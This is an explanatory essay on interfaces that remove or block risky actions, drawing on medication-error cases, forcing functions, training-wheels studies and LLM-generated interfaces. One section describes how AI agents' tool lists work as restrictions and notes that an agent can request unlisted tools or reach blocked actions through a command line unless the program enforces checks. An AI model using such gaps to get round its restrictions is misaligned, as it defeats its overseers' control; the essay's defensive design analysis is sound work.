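# Interfaces that remove risky options: how they work and whether they reduce error by people and AI agents

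## Removing an option, warning about it, and forbidding it

An adaptive interface changes which controls or inputs it offers according to the user, the task or the state of the system. A banking app may show a transfer button only after the customer has logged in, and a prescribing screen may list different doses for children and adults. Some people loosely call such interfaces "morphic", but the term is not established in the research literature. One way to use an adaptive interface for safety is option removal, which means making a dangerous action unavailable by hiding, disabling or refusing it. Rules and warnings are older and usually cheaper ways to prevent the same action.

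Doctors prescribe methotrexate in high doses for cancer and in low doses for rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis. Arthritis patients take it once or twice a week. Few drugs are taken weekly, and doctors, pharmacists and patients have mistakenly prescribed, dispensed or taken it daily. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation, collects reports of medication errors. Its 2018 bulletin *Call to Action* describes harmful and fatal cases dating back to 1996.

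Suppose a doctor treating arthritis starts to order 2.5 mg of methotrexate every day. If the hospital relies on a written policy that arthritis patients take the drug weekly, the order goes through unless the doctor remembers the policy. The ordering screen could instead show a warning that the doctor can dismiss with a click, or one that stays open until the doctor types a reason. It could also hold the order until a pharmacist approves it. Or it could list only weekly schedules for patients without a cancer diagnosis, so the doctor can't select a daily one.

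### Soft stops, hard stops and the scale from advice to removal

A soft stop is a warning that the user can override alone, whether or not they must first give a reason. A hard stop is a block that the user cannot pass alone. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) counts an alert as a hard stop if it prevents the action altogether or if only a third party can override it. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* (Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes, 2018) uses a slightly looser definition, under which the user may continue after some significant action, such as calling a pharmacist or a specialist.

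Other researchers use "hard stop" far more loosely. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study, applies it to any alert that the prescriber must answer before continuing. Under that definition, a yes-or-no box asking whether the prescriber complies with the state's law would be a hard stop, even though one click is enough to answer it. Two hospitals can therefore both report a "hard stop" when one requires only a click and the other requires a second clinician. The definition from Powers and colleagues distinguishes these cases.

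ISMP, part of the patient-safety organisation ECRI, ranks safety measures by how much they depend on people being careful. ECRI's 2026 version of the ranking, *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP’s Hierarchy of Effectiveness*, puts reminders to "be more careful" at the bottom, with education and written rules not far above. Warnings, checklists and double-checks by a colleague are in the middle. The top measures are designs that make the wrong action impossible or a necessary step unavoidable. One example is an order screen for the cancer drug vincristine that does not let anyone change the route from intravenous.

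The order of the rungs is plausible, but ISMP derives it from human factors engineering, the study of how people and equipment work together, and gives no error rates for the different rungs. A similar scale from NCPS, the patient-safety centre of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, also puts interlocks among the stronger actions and checklists in the middle. The two scales differ on standardisation, which NCPS counts as strong and ISMP as medium. NCPS also places "software enhancements" in the middle, so a new prescribing screen could count as strong or medium, depending on whether one regards it as an interlock or a software enhancement.

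There is more direct evidence that warnings often fail to stop people. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites earlier work in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides may have been correct, since a large share of alerts are clinically irrelevant. But clinicians who dismiss irrelevant alerts all day are likely to dismiss relevant ones too.

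Requiring a colleague's involvement can also fail, though less obviously. ISMP describes an elderly man with rheumatoid arthritis who took 2.5 mg of methotrexate twice a week at home. When he entered hospital with renal failure, a physician recorded the dose as twice daily and made it an active order. A pharmacist noticed the daily order and told the physician that the hospital required a chemotherapy template for daily methotrexate, but did not check whether the patient had cancer. The physician filled in the template. An oncology pharmacist later discovered the error by talking to the patient and corrected the order, but not the list of home medications. At discharge, the physician copied the wrong dose from that list, and the patient received the drug twice daily for more than a week at a nursing facility before returning to hospital, where he died.

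The hospital had made the template compulsory, presumably so that somebody would confirm a cancer diagnosis, but it was completed without that confirmation. An order screen without a daily option for this patient would have stopped the first order, but not the second unless the same restriction had also covered the discharge list.

ISMP (2024) recommends that methotrexate orders default to a weekly schedule, and that a hard stop require verification of a suitable cancer diagnosis before any daily order. A default is weaker than removal because it fills in the safe choice but leaves the dangerous one on the list. Many hospitals had neither safeguard fully in place. When 501 US hospitals assessed their own precautions for methotrexate outside cancer care, their mean score was 50 per cent, the lowest among the 11 high-risk medications assessed. Software was part of the cause. ISMP found that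 some systems listed common daily and weekly orders together and did not let the hospital edit the list. The 2026 edition of ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* still includes accidental daily dosing among its problems.

### Slips, mistakes and violations

How much removing an option can help depends on what caused the wrong action. The psychologist James Reason sorted unsafe acts by the intention behind them, separating failures of execution from failures of planning (*Understanding adverse events*, 1995). Slips and lapses are both failures to carry out a correct intention. A slip is a wrong action, such as pressing the wrong key, and a lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step. A mistake is an error in the intention itself, such as choosing the wrong drug for the disease. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a violation as a deliberate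 deviation from a rule or procedure, and Reason does not class it as an error.

One of the deaths in ISMP's bulletin began with a slip. A pharmacy technician was entering a telephone prescription for metolazone, a diuretic, at 2.5 mg daily. She searched by the first three letters of the name and the strength, and selected methotrexate, which also begins with "met" and comes in 2.5 mg tablets. The pharmacist did not notice, and the patient took methotrexate every day and died less than a month later. The technician knew which drug she wanted, and she could not have entered the wrong order if the system had not offered daily methotrexate for a patient with no cancer on record. Removal is best suited to slips, because a user cannot accidentally select an option that isn't there.

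Removing an option prevents a mistake only if the faulty plan requires that option and the designer foresaw that plan. A doctor who wrongly believes methotrexate is taken daily will look for the daily option, fail to find it and probably learn why. But a doctor who has wrongly diagnosed arthritis will still find weekly methotrexate on the list and can order it.

In practice, investigators often cannot tell these categories apart. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors*, which applied Reason's scheme to real prescriptions, found that some errors fitted more than one category. A daily order for methotrexate may come from habit or from ignorance, and it looks the same in the record. This is a modest argument for removal over training, because removing an option works the same way for either cause, whereas training can correct ignorance but does little to prevent a stray click.

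Violations are harder to prevent by removing an option. Reason traced his interest in them to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In his chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, he identifies mistakes by the people who planned the experiment, one serious slip by an operator, who let the reactor's power fall below the required level, and then a series of deliberate departures from the safe operating procedures. Those departures were consistent with the operators' goal of setting up the conditions for repeated tests of an electrical device. People in that position have a reason to want the forbidden action, and they still have it after the option is removed, so removing it may stop them or may lead them to look for another way.

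### Forcing functions

Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) gives the general theory of such designs, which it calls forcing functions. These are constraints that prevent the next step if an earlier one has failed. Norman takes three kinds from safety engineering.

- An interlock makes operations happen in the proper order. Opening the door of a microwave oven cuts the power, so nobody can reach inside while it is running.
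- A lock-in keeps an operation going until the user has done what is necessary. A word processor will not close on unsaved work until the user has answered a prompt.
- A lockout keeps people away from a danger or prevents an event. In many American public buildings a gate at ground level stops people who are fleeing a fire from running on down into the basement.

Some forcing functions are soft stops, which people can override. A user can dismiss the prompt about unsaved work by clicking "don't save", and anyone who means to go to the basement can open the gate. Norman approves of the gate because it makes people realise that they are leaving the ground floor but isn't enough of a nuisance for them to prop it open. He warns that people disable forcing functions that get in their way. For instance, some train and machine operators tied down the "dead man's switch", a control that stops the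 machine when the operator lets go.

Norman also points out that a physical constraint works better if people can see it in advance, because it then narrows their choices before they act. Otherwise, it stops the wrong action only after they have tried it. Screen designers face the same choice of whether to make a constraint visible in advance.

### Hiding, disabling and enforcing

A designer can withhold an action by hiding its control or by visibly disabling it, usually by turning it grey. A grey button shows users that the function exists but is currently unavailable, and it can carry an explanation. Hiding the control leaves a tidier screen, but users who need the function cannot tell whether it is missing, forbidden or in another menu. Both techniques concern what the screen displays, whereas enforcement is a check in the underlying system that blocks a withheld action however anyone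 requests it.

The distinction matters because software engineers have long kept the screen separate from the functions behind it. *Bringing Robustness to End-User Programming* (Baron and Girard, 2001) describes GenBuild, a tool that lets people who cannot program assemble an application from functions that an expert has written. In its tic-tac-toe example, one function reports what is in a given square, and the expert attaches the condition that the row and column numbers must both be between 1 and 3. GenBuild generates a button and a dialogue box for the function and tests the condition before calling it, so the function does not run if the user types 4. GenBuild also greys out the design area and blocks changes to it while the user is test-running the application.

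GenBuild, however, checks the conditions in the layer between the screen and the function. The expert writes them as C++ comments, which the compiler ignores. If another program called the function directly, it would run without a check unless the expert had also written one into the function itself.

Hiding an option without enforcing the restriction leaves the same gap. The action often remains reachable through a keyboard shortcut, a saved link, a command line or a different program connected to the same database. These routes matter little for slips, because people rarely type a command by accident, but they matter a great deal when someone wants the action, since that person will look for a route and needs only one. Enforcement blocks the action in both cases, provided that every route passes through the check.

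Restricting the options on an order screen may not be enough when the error can happen later, as it can with vincristine. The drug is meant for injection into a vein and usually kills if it enters the spinal fluid. ISMP counts more than 130 cases worldwide of vincristine given by the wrong route, often because somebody picked up the vincristine syringe instead of one meant for the spine. An order screen that fixes the route as intravenous does not prevent this, because the order is correct and the error happens at the bedside. ISMP recommends that the pharmacy dilute the drug in a small bag holding 25 or 50 millilitres, which is too much to inject into the spine. It knows of no accidental spinal injection from such a bag. Some cases may have gone unreported, but the volume is a physical barrier that does not depend on anybody's attention.

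### The set of available actions

Let F be the set of all actions a system can carry out, and let A(user, task, state) be the subset of F available to a particular user, for a particular task, in a particular state of the system. Actions in F but not in A are withheld. An interface is fixed if A is always the same, and adaptive if A varies with at least one of the three terms.

For the microwave oven, A depends only on the state, and it contains "heat" only when the door is shut. For methotrexate, A(doctor, arthritis prescription, no cancer on record) would contain the weekly order but not the daily one, while A(oncologist, chemotherapy, cancer on record) could contain both. If the interface hides the daily order without enforcing the restriction, the screen shows only the actions in A, but the underlying system still accepts a larger set.

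The task can also change the set, as Norman found when he was showing photographs in an auditorium. The control panel had a setting for each activity, and the one for a talk with images kept the room lights dim. When an audience member asked a question, Norman tried to raise the lights to see who was speaking. The panel responded as if the talk had ended, raising the screen into the ceiling and switching off the projector. In the notation, no task had both "project" and "raise the lights" in its set. This is a wrongful block, because the interface withheld a correct and needed action. Norman still thinks controls should be organised by activity, but he concludes that manual controls must remain for cases the designer did not foresee.

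### AI agents and their tools

The notation applies to software users as well as human ones. An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools or operating a screen. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as reading a file or sending an email. A language model by itself only produces text, so developers write a program around it that gives it the task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The model outputs a request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text given to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the program stops it.

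The tool list is the agent's counterpart of a menu. If a developer leaves "send email" off the list, the model has no description of that action, much as a doctor has no daily order to click on. As with a menu, hiding an option is different from blocking it. A model can produce the name of a tool that is not on its list, and whether anything then happens depends on whether the surrounding program checks the name before acting on it. Some tools are also much broader than a menu item. An agent with access to a command line can delete files, and on many systems send email, even if its list has no separate tool for either.

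## How an adaptive interface decides what to withhold

In a microwave oven, an engineer determines the set of available actions, A(user, task, state), when designing the wiring. In a hospital or a factory, software has to determine it by working out who is at the screen, what they are trying to do and what could go wrong, all before the person acts. This process has seven steps: sensing the context, estimating the risk, choosing an interface template, displaying it, enforcing it, handling exceptions and logging. An interface template is a predefined set of controls and permitted inputs for one kind of task or user.

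De Florio and Blondia (2015), in *Safety Enhancement Through Situation-Aware User Interfaces*, propose a similar loop, in which software collects and analyses the user's actions, identifies the situation, then plans and carries out a response. They designed it for safety-critical systems, where an authorised operator might be exhausted or drugged, or a stranger might have taken over after the operator logged in. Their proof of concept is a small window with a control for entering an age, a text box and a button labelled "Push Me". They did not test whether it prevents errors.

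### From sensing to logging

Sensing turns signals into a description of the user, the task and the system. These signals can be as simple as a login name, a diagnosis in a patient's record or a switch on a door. De Florio and Blondia recorded every click and keystroke with its time. *Towards Modern Inclusive Factories* (Villani, Sabattini and colleagues, 2017) proposes an interface for industrial machines that would estimate a worker's skill from how long the worker takes to move between screens, and strain from eye movements, heart rate, skin response and adrenaline levels.

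One signal can have several causes, so an adaptive interface can misread it. A worker's heart rate rises under mental strain, but also after they lift a heavy box. A login identifies the account, not the person using it. A patient's record may show no cancer because the patient has none, or because notes from another hospital haven't arrived. In the second case, a screen that relies on the record will withhold daily methotrexate from somebody who needs it.

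The next step uses this description to estimate how likely an action is to be wrong and how much damage it could do. Often the result is only a flag. De Florio and Blondia's program flags a user who presses the button before entering anything, presses it several times in a row, or types more than three characters a second, which they treat as a sign of distress. In one run, a burst of 4.7 characters a second set off the third rule. But three characters a second is only about 36 words a minute, and many office workers type faster than that. De Florio and Blondia call their rules naive and use them only as illustrations. Still, the example shows that a threshold can easily flag competent users if nobody has tested it on the people who will use the system.

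*InfraMind* (2025), a framework for AI agents that operate industrial management software, combines two ways of estimating risk. It compares the appearance of every control on the screen with a blacklist and prevents the agent from exploring any that resemble an entry. Before the agent carries out a plan, a language model checks whether the instruction could be harmful, and if so, the agent asks the operator to confirm. The blacklist is more predictable, but it misses dangerous buttons that nobody thought to include. The language model may catch those buttons, but it can also mistake harmless ones for dangerous ones.

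The software then uses the estimate to choose a template. In Villani and colleagues' scheme, inexperienced workers lose the most advanced functions and get preset "recipes" for running the machine. They see only the most severe alarms, and the software delays minor ones until the end of the working day where necessary. Experts see every alarm and an overview of the whole plant. The scheme aims to reduce workers' mental load, which may reduce errors but differs from blocking a specific error.

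Templates are coarse, so they can fit a person badly. An older machinist may know the machine thoroughly but barely know the computer, so Villani and colleagues consider experience with the task separately from experience with the interface. A template can also withhold the wrong thing, such as a seemingly minor alarm that is delayed until evening but was the first sign of a serious fault.

Displaying the template also creates a risk if the layout changes for a practised user, because people who use a screen every day stop reading it and click from habit. *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits* (2020) found that habits improved performance in a task where people chose between options, but that changing the interface significantly reduced the gains. According to *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), unexpected changes to menus can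 also increase mental load and lead people to reject the adaptation.

When a menu changes, misplaced clicks matter more for safety than lost time. Suppose an interface hides the third item in a menu and the fourth moves up to fill the gap. A user who clicks the third position from habit now selects the wrong item, so the restriction itself causes an error. Greying out the item avoids this because everything stays where it was. If items must move, they can move gradually. *Foraging-based Optimization of Menu Systems* (2020) proposes limiting how far each command can move from its old position, though this also limits how much the layout can improve.

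A related problem is that an interface can change after an agent observes it but before the agent acts. *LUMOS* (2026), which describes software that lets AI agents operate ordinary applications, lists this among its limitations. People have the same difficulty when a button appears under a finger that is already moving.

Enforcement accepts or refuses each request when it arrives. It fails if some routes bypass the check, and De Florio and Blondia's prototype is open to this because they put the analysis inside the graphical interface. It can also fail by using an outdated context. For example, a doctor may open an order screen just before a blood test reveals kidney failure. If the system checks the order against the context in which it drew the screen, it can accept an order that is no longer safe. The check therefore has to read the context again when the request arrives.

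Some refusals will be wrong, so the interface needs a way to review them. It considers further evidence, such as a password, a reason or a colleague's approval, and then either grants temporary permission or makes the refusal final. In De Florio and Blondia's prototype, a run of senseless actions suggests that a different person is at the controls, and the interface disables functions until the user enters their credentials again. De Florio and Blondia accept this "loss in availability" in exchange for safety.

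A password is a reasonable way to detect a stranger but a poor way to detect exhaustion, since a tired operator still knows the password and gets every function back. The lockout could also happen during an emergency, when people type fast and press the same button repeatedly, because the prototype's rules flag that behaviour as suspicious.

Logs record what happened at each of these steps so that designers can investigate accidents and correct the rules. *LLM-Driven Accessible Interface* (2026) calls for a traceable link between the user's profile, the rule that changed the interface and the resulting screen. Without that link, an investigator who knows what a doctor clicked may not know which other options were available. Logs also can't show how many people wanted a hidden option, because nobody can click on it. A designer who wants to find options that were wrongly blocked should therefore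 grey them out and record clicks on them, or give users an easy way to report that something is missing.

### Four ways of choosing

Designers can base the template on the user's role or the state of the system, or let the user or a language model select it.

| Way of choosing | What determines the available actions | Burden on the user | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template by role | The role attached to the account | Low, since the screen stays the same | The person has work outside the role, or is using a colleague's account |
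| Levels unlocked by the user | The user's own decision | Time spent changing settings | The user unlocks a level too early, or never does |
| Rules driven by system state | Sensors and records | Controls come and go, but for reasons the user can learn | A reading is wrong, or the designer did not foresee the state |
| Interface generated by a language model | The model's interpretation of the request and its context | Controls may differ every time | The model leaves out a needed control or adds a dangerous one |

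Roles are the easiest to inspect, because an administrator can read all the permissions in advance. Villani and colleagues cite an earlier industrial system that showed different information to managers, supervisors and maintenance staff according to their login. But a role does not change with the situation, so an oncologist with permission to order daily methotrexate can still select it by accident for a patient with arthritis.

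Letting users unlock levels means the interface doesn't have to guess what they can handle. *Say It or Grab It* (2026), a study of mixed-reality interfaces, explains that user control avoids inaccurate guesses but adds the effort of configuring the system, and cites evidence that users find this effort especially burdensome when pressed for time. A more basic weakness for safety is that a restriction users can unlock alone is only a soft stop, which depends on the judgement of the people it is supposed to protect. Letting users unlock levels makes more sense for beginners, who mainly need fewer distractions.

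Rules that follow the state of the system work well when that state is easy to measure, such as whether a door is open, but they become less reliable when the software has to infer what somebody intends. Experiments on interfaces that rearrange controls give some idea of how much accuracy matters. *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006) tested two adaptive designs and found that people worked faster with both when the adaptation was 70 per cent accurate than when it was 30 per cent accurate. Users complained that the design that moved controls was unstable. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) found that greater predictability and greater accuracy each made people more satisfied, and that greater accuracy also improved their performance.

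These experiments concern convenience, and results are mixed even for that purpose, according to a wider review of evaluations in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009). A wrong guess slows the user down if the interface only rearranges controls, but it wrongly blocks an action if the interface withholds them. A level of accuracy that is good enough for a toolbar may therefore be far too low for a safety restriction.

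### Interfaces generated by language models

Older adaptive interfaces mostly rearranged or resized controls that a programmer had already made. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) describes newer systems in which a language model creates temporary controls for the task at hand. The system in *Just-In-Time Objectives* (2025) also works this way, inferring a person's goal from their activity and generating options to suit it. The paper acknowledges that adaptive interfaces have often been unpredictable and taken control away from users.

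*MorphGUI* (Calò, Sillano and De Russis, 2026) comes closest to the "morphic" label, at least in name. It is meant to let people who cannot program customise an application by describing the changes they want. The user enters what a component should do in one box and how it should look in another. A language model, GPT-4o, writes the code, and the program validates it and updates the screen while the application is running. Users can go back to an earlier version.

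Calò and colleagues asked 18 people to turn a basic calendar into two target designs, with up to ten attempts at each. They scored how closely the results matched the targets in layout, colours, navigation and display of events. The average match was 74.7 per cent for the simple target and 70.2 per cent for the complex one. Participants rated the system 68 out of 100 on average on a standard usability questionnaire. The system had separate boxes for instructions about function and appearance, but participants often confused them, putting nearly as many instructions about appearance in the function box as in the correct one.

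The study measured how closely people could reproduce a calendar, not whether they then made fewer errors using it, so none of this is evidence of safety. A 70 per cent match may be respectable for a calendar, but on a prescribing screen the missing part could be the dose limit. Customisation also lets people remove a safeguard as easily as add one. According to the project's web page, Politecnico di Torino's *MorphGUI*, customisation does not alter the application's core functions. If so, the underlying system could still enforce a safeguard whatever users changed on the screen. But Calò and colleagues leave automated tests of whether customised versions still work properly to future research.

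Promptions, a free software framework from Microsoft, instead adds controls to an AI chat so that users can adjust an answer without rewriting their request. Microsoft's *Promptions helps make AI prompting more precise with dynamic UI controls* gives the example of a user who asks for an explanation of a spreadsheet formula. One module reads the request and generates options, such as the level of detail and whether the user wants to apply the formula or fix it. A second module writes the explanation and rewrites it whenever the user changes an option.

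The framework grew out of an experiment in *Dynamic Prompt Middleware* (Drosos, Williams and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first surveyed 38 employees of a large software company, who wanted more control over AI explanations and controls that suited the task. They then had 16 people get explanations of code, formulas, texts and data analysis, using generated options for three tasks and a fixed list for another three. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the generated options as more effective for controlling the answers (6.44 against 5.81). They were also less inclined to want further control when using them (2.75 against 4.44).

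The fixed list scored better than the generated options for explaining a piece of Python code, and some participants thought it would be easier to use under time pressure. With the generated options, people sometimes could not tell what a choice would do until they saw the new answer. The ratings reflect only what participants thought of the tools. Drosos and colleagues asked them how confident they were that they could answer questions about the material, but did not test whether they could.

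Promptions doesn't remove options, because the user can still type any request, but developers could use similar technology to build an interface that does. Microsoft's *If You’re Building UI for AI, Give Users the Power of Choice* suggests that clinicians could use generated controls to refine symptoms, risk factors and treatment priorities. An experiment on explaining formulas gives little reason to trust these controls in clinical work. If the model left out a relevant risk factor, a busy clinician might not think to add it.

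For now, it is safer to let a language model arrange the screen but not decide which actions are permitted. A fixed rule, based on the user's role and the state of the system, can define the set of permitted actions, A, and enforce it beneath the interface. A badly generated screen could still hide something useful, but it could not make a forbidden action possible.

### Is open chat too unconstrained?

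Some people working on AI safety think ordinary chat should constrain its users more. They argue for "sculpted interaction" because a well-behaved model can still produce bad results through a bad interface. A chat box accepts any request and returns fluent text, so users have to divide up the task, check each claim and notice when the answer has drifted from what they meant, and many will not bother. A better interface would build those steps into the work, making careful use easier than careless use.

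One such tool helps people check an argument. It breaks a text into definitions and claims and shows how they depend on one another. The user can then edit each claim as a semi-formal proof before a language model translates it into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The computer can confirm that the proof is valid, but the tool leaves the user to judge whether it still expresses the original idea, because only a person can do that.

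Narrowing an interface can make it less useful. Chat became popular partly because the same text box can explain a formula, draft a letter or plan a holiday, while an interface built for proofs can't handle such varied tasks. Drosos and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when participants using the fixed list wanted options that were not on it. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that disabling functions for less skilled workers may slow production, and propose training to offset this.

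The argument is strongest for repeated tasks in which errors have serious consequences and the right steps are well known, such as prescribing, and much weaker for open-ended work, where a designer cannot predict what people will need. Supporters cite their own experience with such tools but no controlled comparison with chat, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A restriction is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the legitimate use it blocks, a comparison that simple algebra can make explicit.

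### When withholding an action is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that an attempted action is an error, H the harm if the error goes through, and B the harm from blocking the action when it is correct. H and B must be in the same unit, such as money or hours of work.

If the interface allows the action, the expected loss is pH. If it blocks the action, errors do no harm but correct attempts fail, so the expected loss is (1 − p)B. Blocking is better when

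pH > (1 − p)B.

Adding pB to both sides gives p(B + H) > B, so the interface should withhold the action when

p > B/(B + H).

The numbers here and in the rest of this section are made up for illustration. If p = 0.2, H = 100 and B = 10, the threshold is 10/110, or about 0.09, and p is well above it. Blocking prevents an expected harm of 20 and causes an expected loss of 8, for a net benefit of 12 per attempt.

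The threshold falls as the harm grows. If H were 10,000, blocking the action would be justified even if only about one attempt in a thousand were an error. The threshold also falls as B shrinks. Nobody has a good reason to inject vincristine into the spinal fluid, so B is practically zero and a block is justified however rare the error. Designers can often reduce B. For example, if a pharmacist can approve a refused order within two minutes, a wrongful block briefly delays treatment instead of preventing it.

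An adaptive interface can improve on these figures by distinguishing errors from correct attempts. If it sensed the context perfectly, it would block every error and nothing else, and the benefit would rise from 12 to 20 per attempt. Suppose instead that it correctly classifies the same share, a, of errors and of correct attempts. The benefit is then 20a − 8(1 − a). At 90 per cent accuracy this is 17.2, but at 50 per cent it is only 6, less than the 12 from blocking every attempt. With these numbers, it beats a blanket block only if its accuracy exceeds about 71 per cent.

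So far the calculation assumes that every block holds. In practice, some people find a workaround, which is another route to the same goal. Let w be the share of blocked attempts that go through anyway, and K the extra harm that the detour causes, for example because a handwritten order skips the usual dose check. For the remaining share, 1 − w, the block works as before. For the share w, it achieves nothing and adds K. The net benefit per attempt is therefore

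(1 − w)[pH − (1 − p)B] − wK.

With no workarounds, the benefit is still 12. If w = 0.5 and K = 15, the benefit is 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 15 = −1.5, and the hospital would have been better off without the block. With K still at 15, the benefit reaches zero when w is 12/27, or about 44 per cent.

This formula assumes that people work around the block equally often whether their attempt was an error or correct. If they don't, the two groups need separate shares. Let e be the share of blocked errors that go through and c the share of blocked correct attempts that do. Then w = pe + (1 − p)c, and the net benefit is

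p(1 − e)H − (1 − p)(1 − c)B − wK.

A restriction can be useful or harmful at the same overall rate of workarounds. With w held at 0.5, the benefit is 9.5 if no errors get through and all the workarounds come from people whose action was correct. It is −12.5 if every error gets through and correct attempts make up the rest of the workarounds.

The cause of the error suggests which case to expect. For slips, e should be low, because people don't want an order they clicked on by accident. For mistakes, the assumption of equal shares is more reasonable, because a doctor who is wrong about the dose is as confident as one who is right and may be just as persistent. For deliberate violations, e may be higher than c, because people who expect a block may have planned a way round it.

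Estimating these quantities is harder than combining them. A hospital can have pharmacists review a sample of refused orders to estimate p, and researchers have measured some wrongful blocks in prescribing. But a log of refusals does not show what people did next, so finding w requires tracing the refused orders to see whether the patients received the drug anyway.

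## Hiding functions from people who are learning a system

Beginners make many errors and at first need only a few of a program's functions, so blocking the others rarely gets in their way. In the decision rule above, p is therefore high and B is low, which favours withholding those functions. Researchers have tested such restrictions on learners since the early 1980s, mostly with office and design software.

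### The training-wheels word processor

John Carroll and his colleagues at IBM watched people learn a commercial word processor and identified the seven or eight errors that caused new users the most trouble. Beginners often opened advanced functions too early and got lost in them. Carroll and David Boor then modified the program to make those errors impossible and to limit it to creating, revising and printing documents.

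Carroll (1983), in *Presentation and Form in User Interface Architecture*, explains that the menus of this "Training System" looked exactly like those of the full version. If a learner chose a blocked item, the system showed a message naming the item and stating that it "is not available on the Training System". The learner stayed in the same place and could immediately choose something else. In the full version, the same choice would have started the function and usually led to trouble. Learners could therefore see where the advanced functions were and select them without running them.

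People using the Training System started typing in less than half the time taken by the best group on the full version. By the end of the experiment they could type and print a simple letter more than twice as fast. They also did better on a test of how the system worked and had a better attitude to work in general. Carroll gives these results as ratios, without the number of participants, so their precision is hard to judge.

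*Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System* (Carroll and Carrithers, 1984) reports two experiments with the restricted word processor, one on learning by doing and one on learning "by the book". People learned more efficiently with the restrictions in both. According to *Progressive Disclosure*, by the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, this research also found that learners on the full system spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the training version blocked.

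Saving a quarter of somebody's time makes them about a third faster, not twice as fast. This suggests that blocked errors were only part of the difference, although the two figures may not describe the same session. Carroll thinks the restricted group also understood the system better. Over the experiment, the share of time they spent on errors fell by almost 50 per cent more than it did for the other group, and over 90 per cent of this improvement came from errors that the Training System did not block.

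The 90 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because a blocked error took only a moment from the start, which left little room for improvement. But the restricted group still got better at avoiding errors the interface didn't block, perhaps simply because they spent more of the session typing and less of it lost in menus.

Most of the blocked errors were probably mistakes rather than slips, since beginners chose the wrong function because they did not know what it did. Carroll's group could foresee these mistakes because they had watched beginners make them.

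### Moving to the full system

Learners eventually need the full system, so the benefit matters more if it lasts. In most experiments that tested this, people who started with a restricted version later did as well as or better than people who had used the full version throughout.

*Learning a word processing system with training wheels and guided exploration* (Catrambone and Carroll, 1987) found that people trained on the restricted word processor were better at the full system's advanced editing functions than people trained on the full system. *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2007) cites the same experiment as finding no difference between the two groups on a follow-up task similar to the first. Both can be true if the advantage appeared only on harder tasks.

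A tighter restriction is riskier. Carroll and Kay (1988), in *Prompting, feedback and error correction in the design of a scenario machine*, tested training simulators that limited the user to a single path through the word processor. The four versions differed in whether they prompted the learner, gave feedback and corrected errors automatically. Overall, people who used these "scenario machines" got started better than people who trained directly on the commercial system. The version that combined prompts with automatic correction was especially efficient.

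But people who trained with prompts and feedback did relatively badly on later tasks that tested whether their learning transferred. Carroll and Kay suggest that too much instruction obscured how the steps of the task fitted together. If they are right, the problem was the amount of guidance rather than the single path, which all four versions had.

Restrictions can also loosen in stages. *Double-fading support* (2000) describes two 30-hour computer-aided design courses for students new to such software. The courses gradually unlocked functions and withdrew detailed guidance. In the first experiment, with 88 students and a program with deep menus, those who started with fewer functions outperformed those who had all of them from the beginning. Students whose guidance faded slowly also did better than those whose guidance faded faster or not at all.

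The approach worked less well in the second experiment, in which 120 students used a program that kept most of the relevant functions permanently visible as icons. This may be because beginners are less likely to get lost in a row of icons than in a deep menu. *Double-fading support* suggests instead that the two kinds of help overcompensated for each other.

Classrooms are a harder test than laboratories. In *The effects of training wheels and self-learning materials in software training*, Bannert (2000) compared 11 word-processing courses taken by 72 university students in total. About half the courses used the standard program, and the rest used a version that blocked every irrelevant function. Independently of this, about half had a human tutor and the rest had written materials. Bannert measured learning time, learning outcome and satisfaction.

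Findlater and McGrenere take the study as a sign that users may not see the value of training wheels in a graphical interface. The study's design also limits what it can show about learning. Everyone in a course had the same interface, so the effect of a good teacher or a keen class could be mistaken for an effect of the software, and 11 courses are too few to even out such differences.

### Finding functions and knowing that they exist

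People who use a restricted interface may never learn what else the system can do, and measures of speed and test scores can miss this. To capture it, Findlater and McGrenere distinguish findability from awareness. Findability is how quickly users can locate a function they know exists. Awareness is how well they notice and can recall functions they have not used or heard about.

They tested both with Microsoft PowerPoint 2003. Ten frequent users first told them which commands they used, and 44 of the 260 commands in the menus and main toolbars counted as basic because at least eight of the ten used them. The researchers then built three interfaces:

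- The full interface offered all 260 commands.
- The minimal interface showed only the 44 basic ones.
- The marked interface also allowed only those 44, but kept most of the others on screen with a faded icon and a small "x". Choosing one brought up a message that it was unavailable for this task.

Thirty people who had never made a presentation in PowerPoint took part, ten with each interface. They first followed instructions to edit a short presentation, using only basic commands. Everyone then used the full interface for a longer task that repeated the earlier commands and added 18 advanced ones. Finally, they marked the functions they definitely remembered on a list of 20 advanced functions that neither task had used, mixed with five that do not exist. The awareness score is the share of real functions a person recognised minus the share of invented ones, with negative scores counted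 as zero.

| Result | Full | Marked | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other items selected while searching, first task | 18.6 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| Real functions recognised | 46% | 43% | 36% |
| Invented functions "recognised" | 10% | 12% | 24% |
| Awareness score, out of 20 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| People who preferred the full interface to the reduced one | not asked | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

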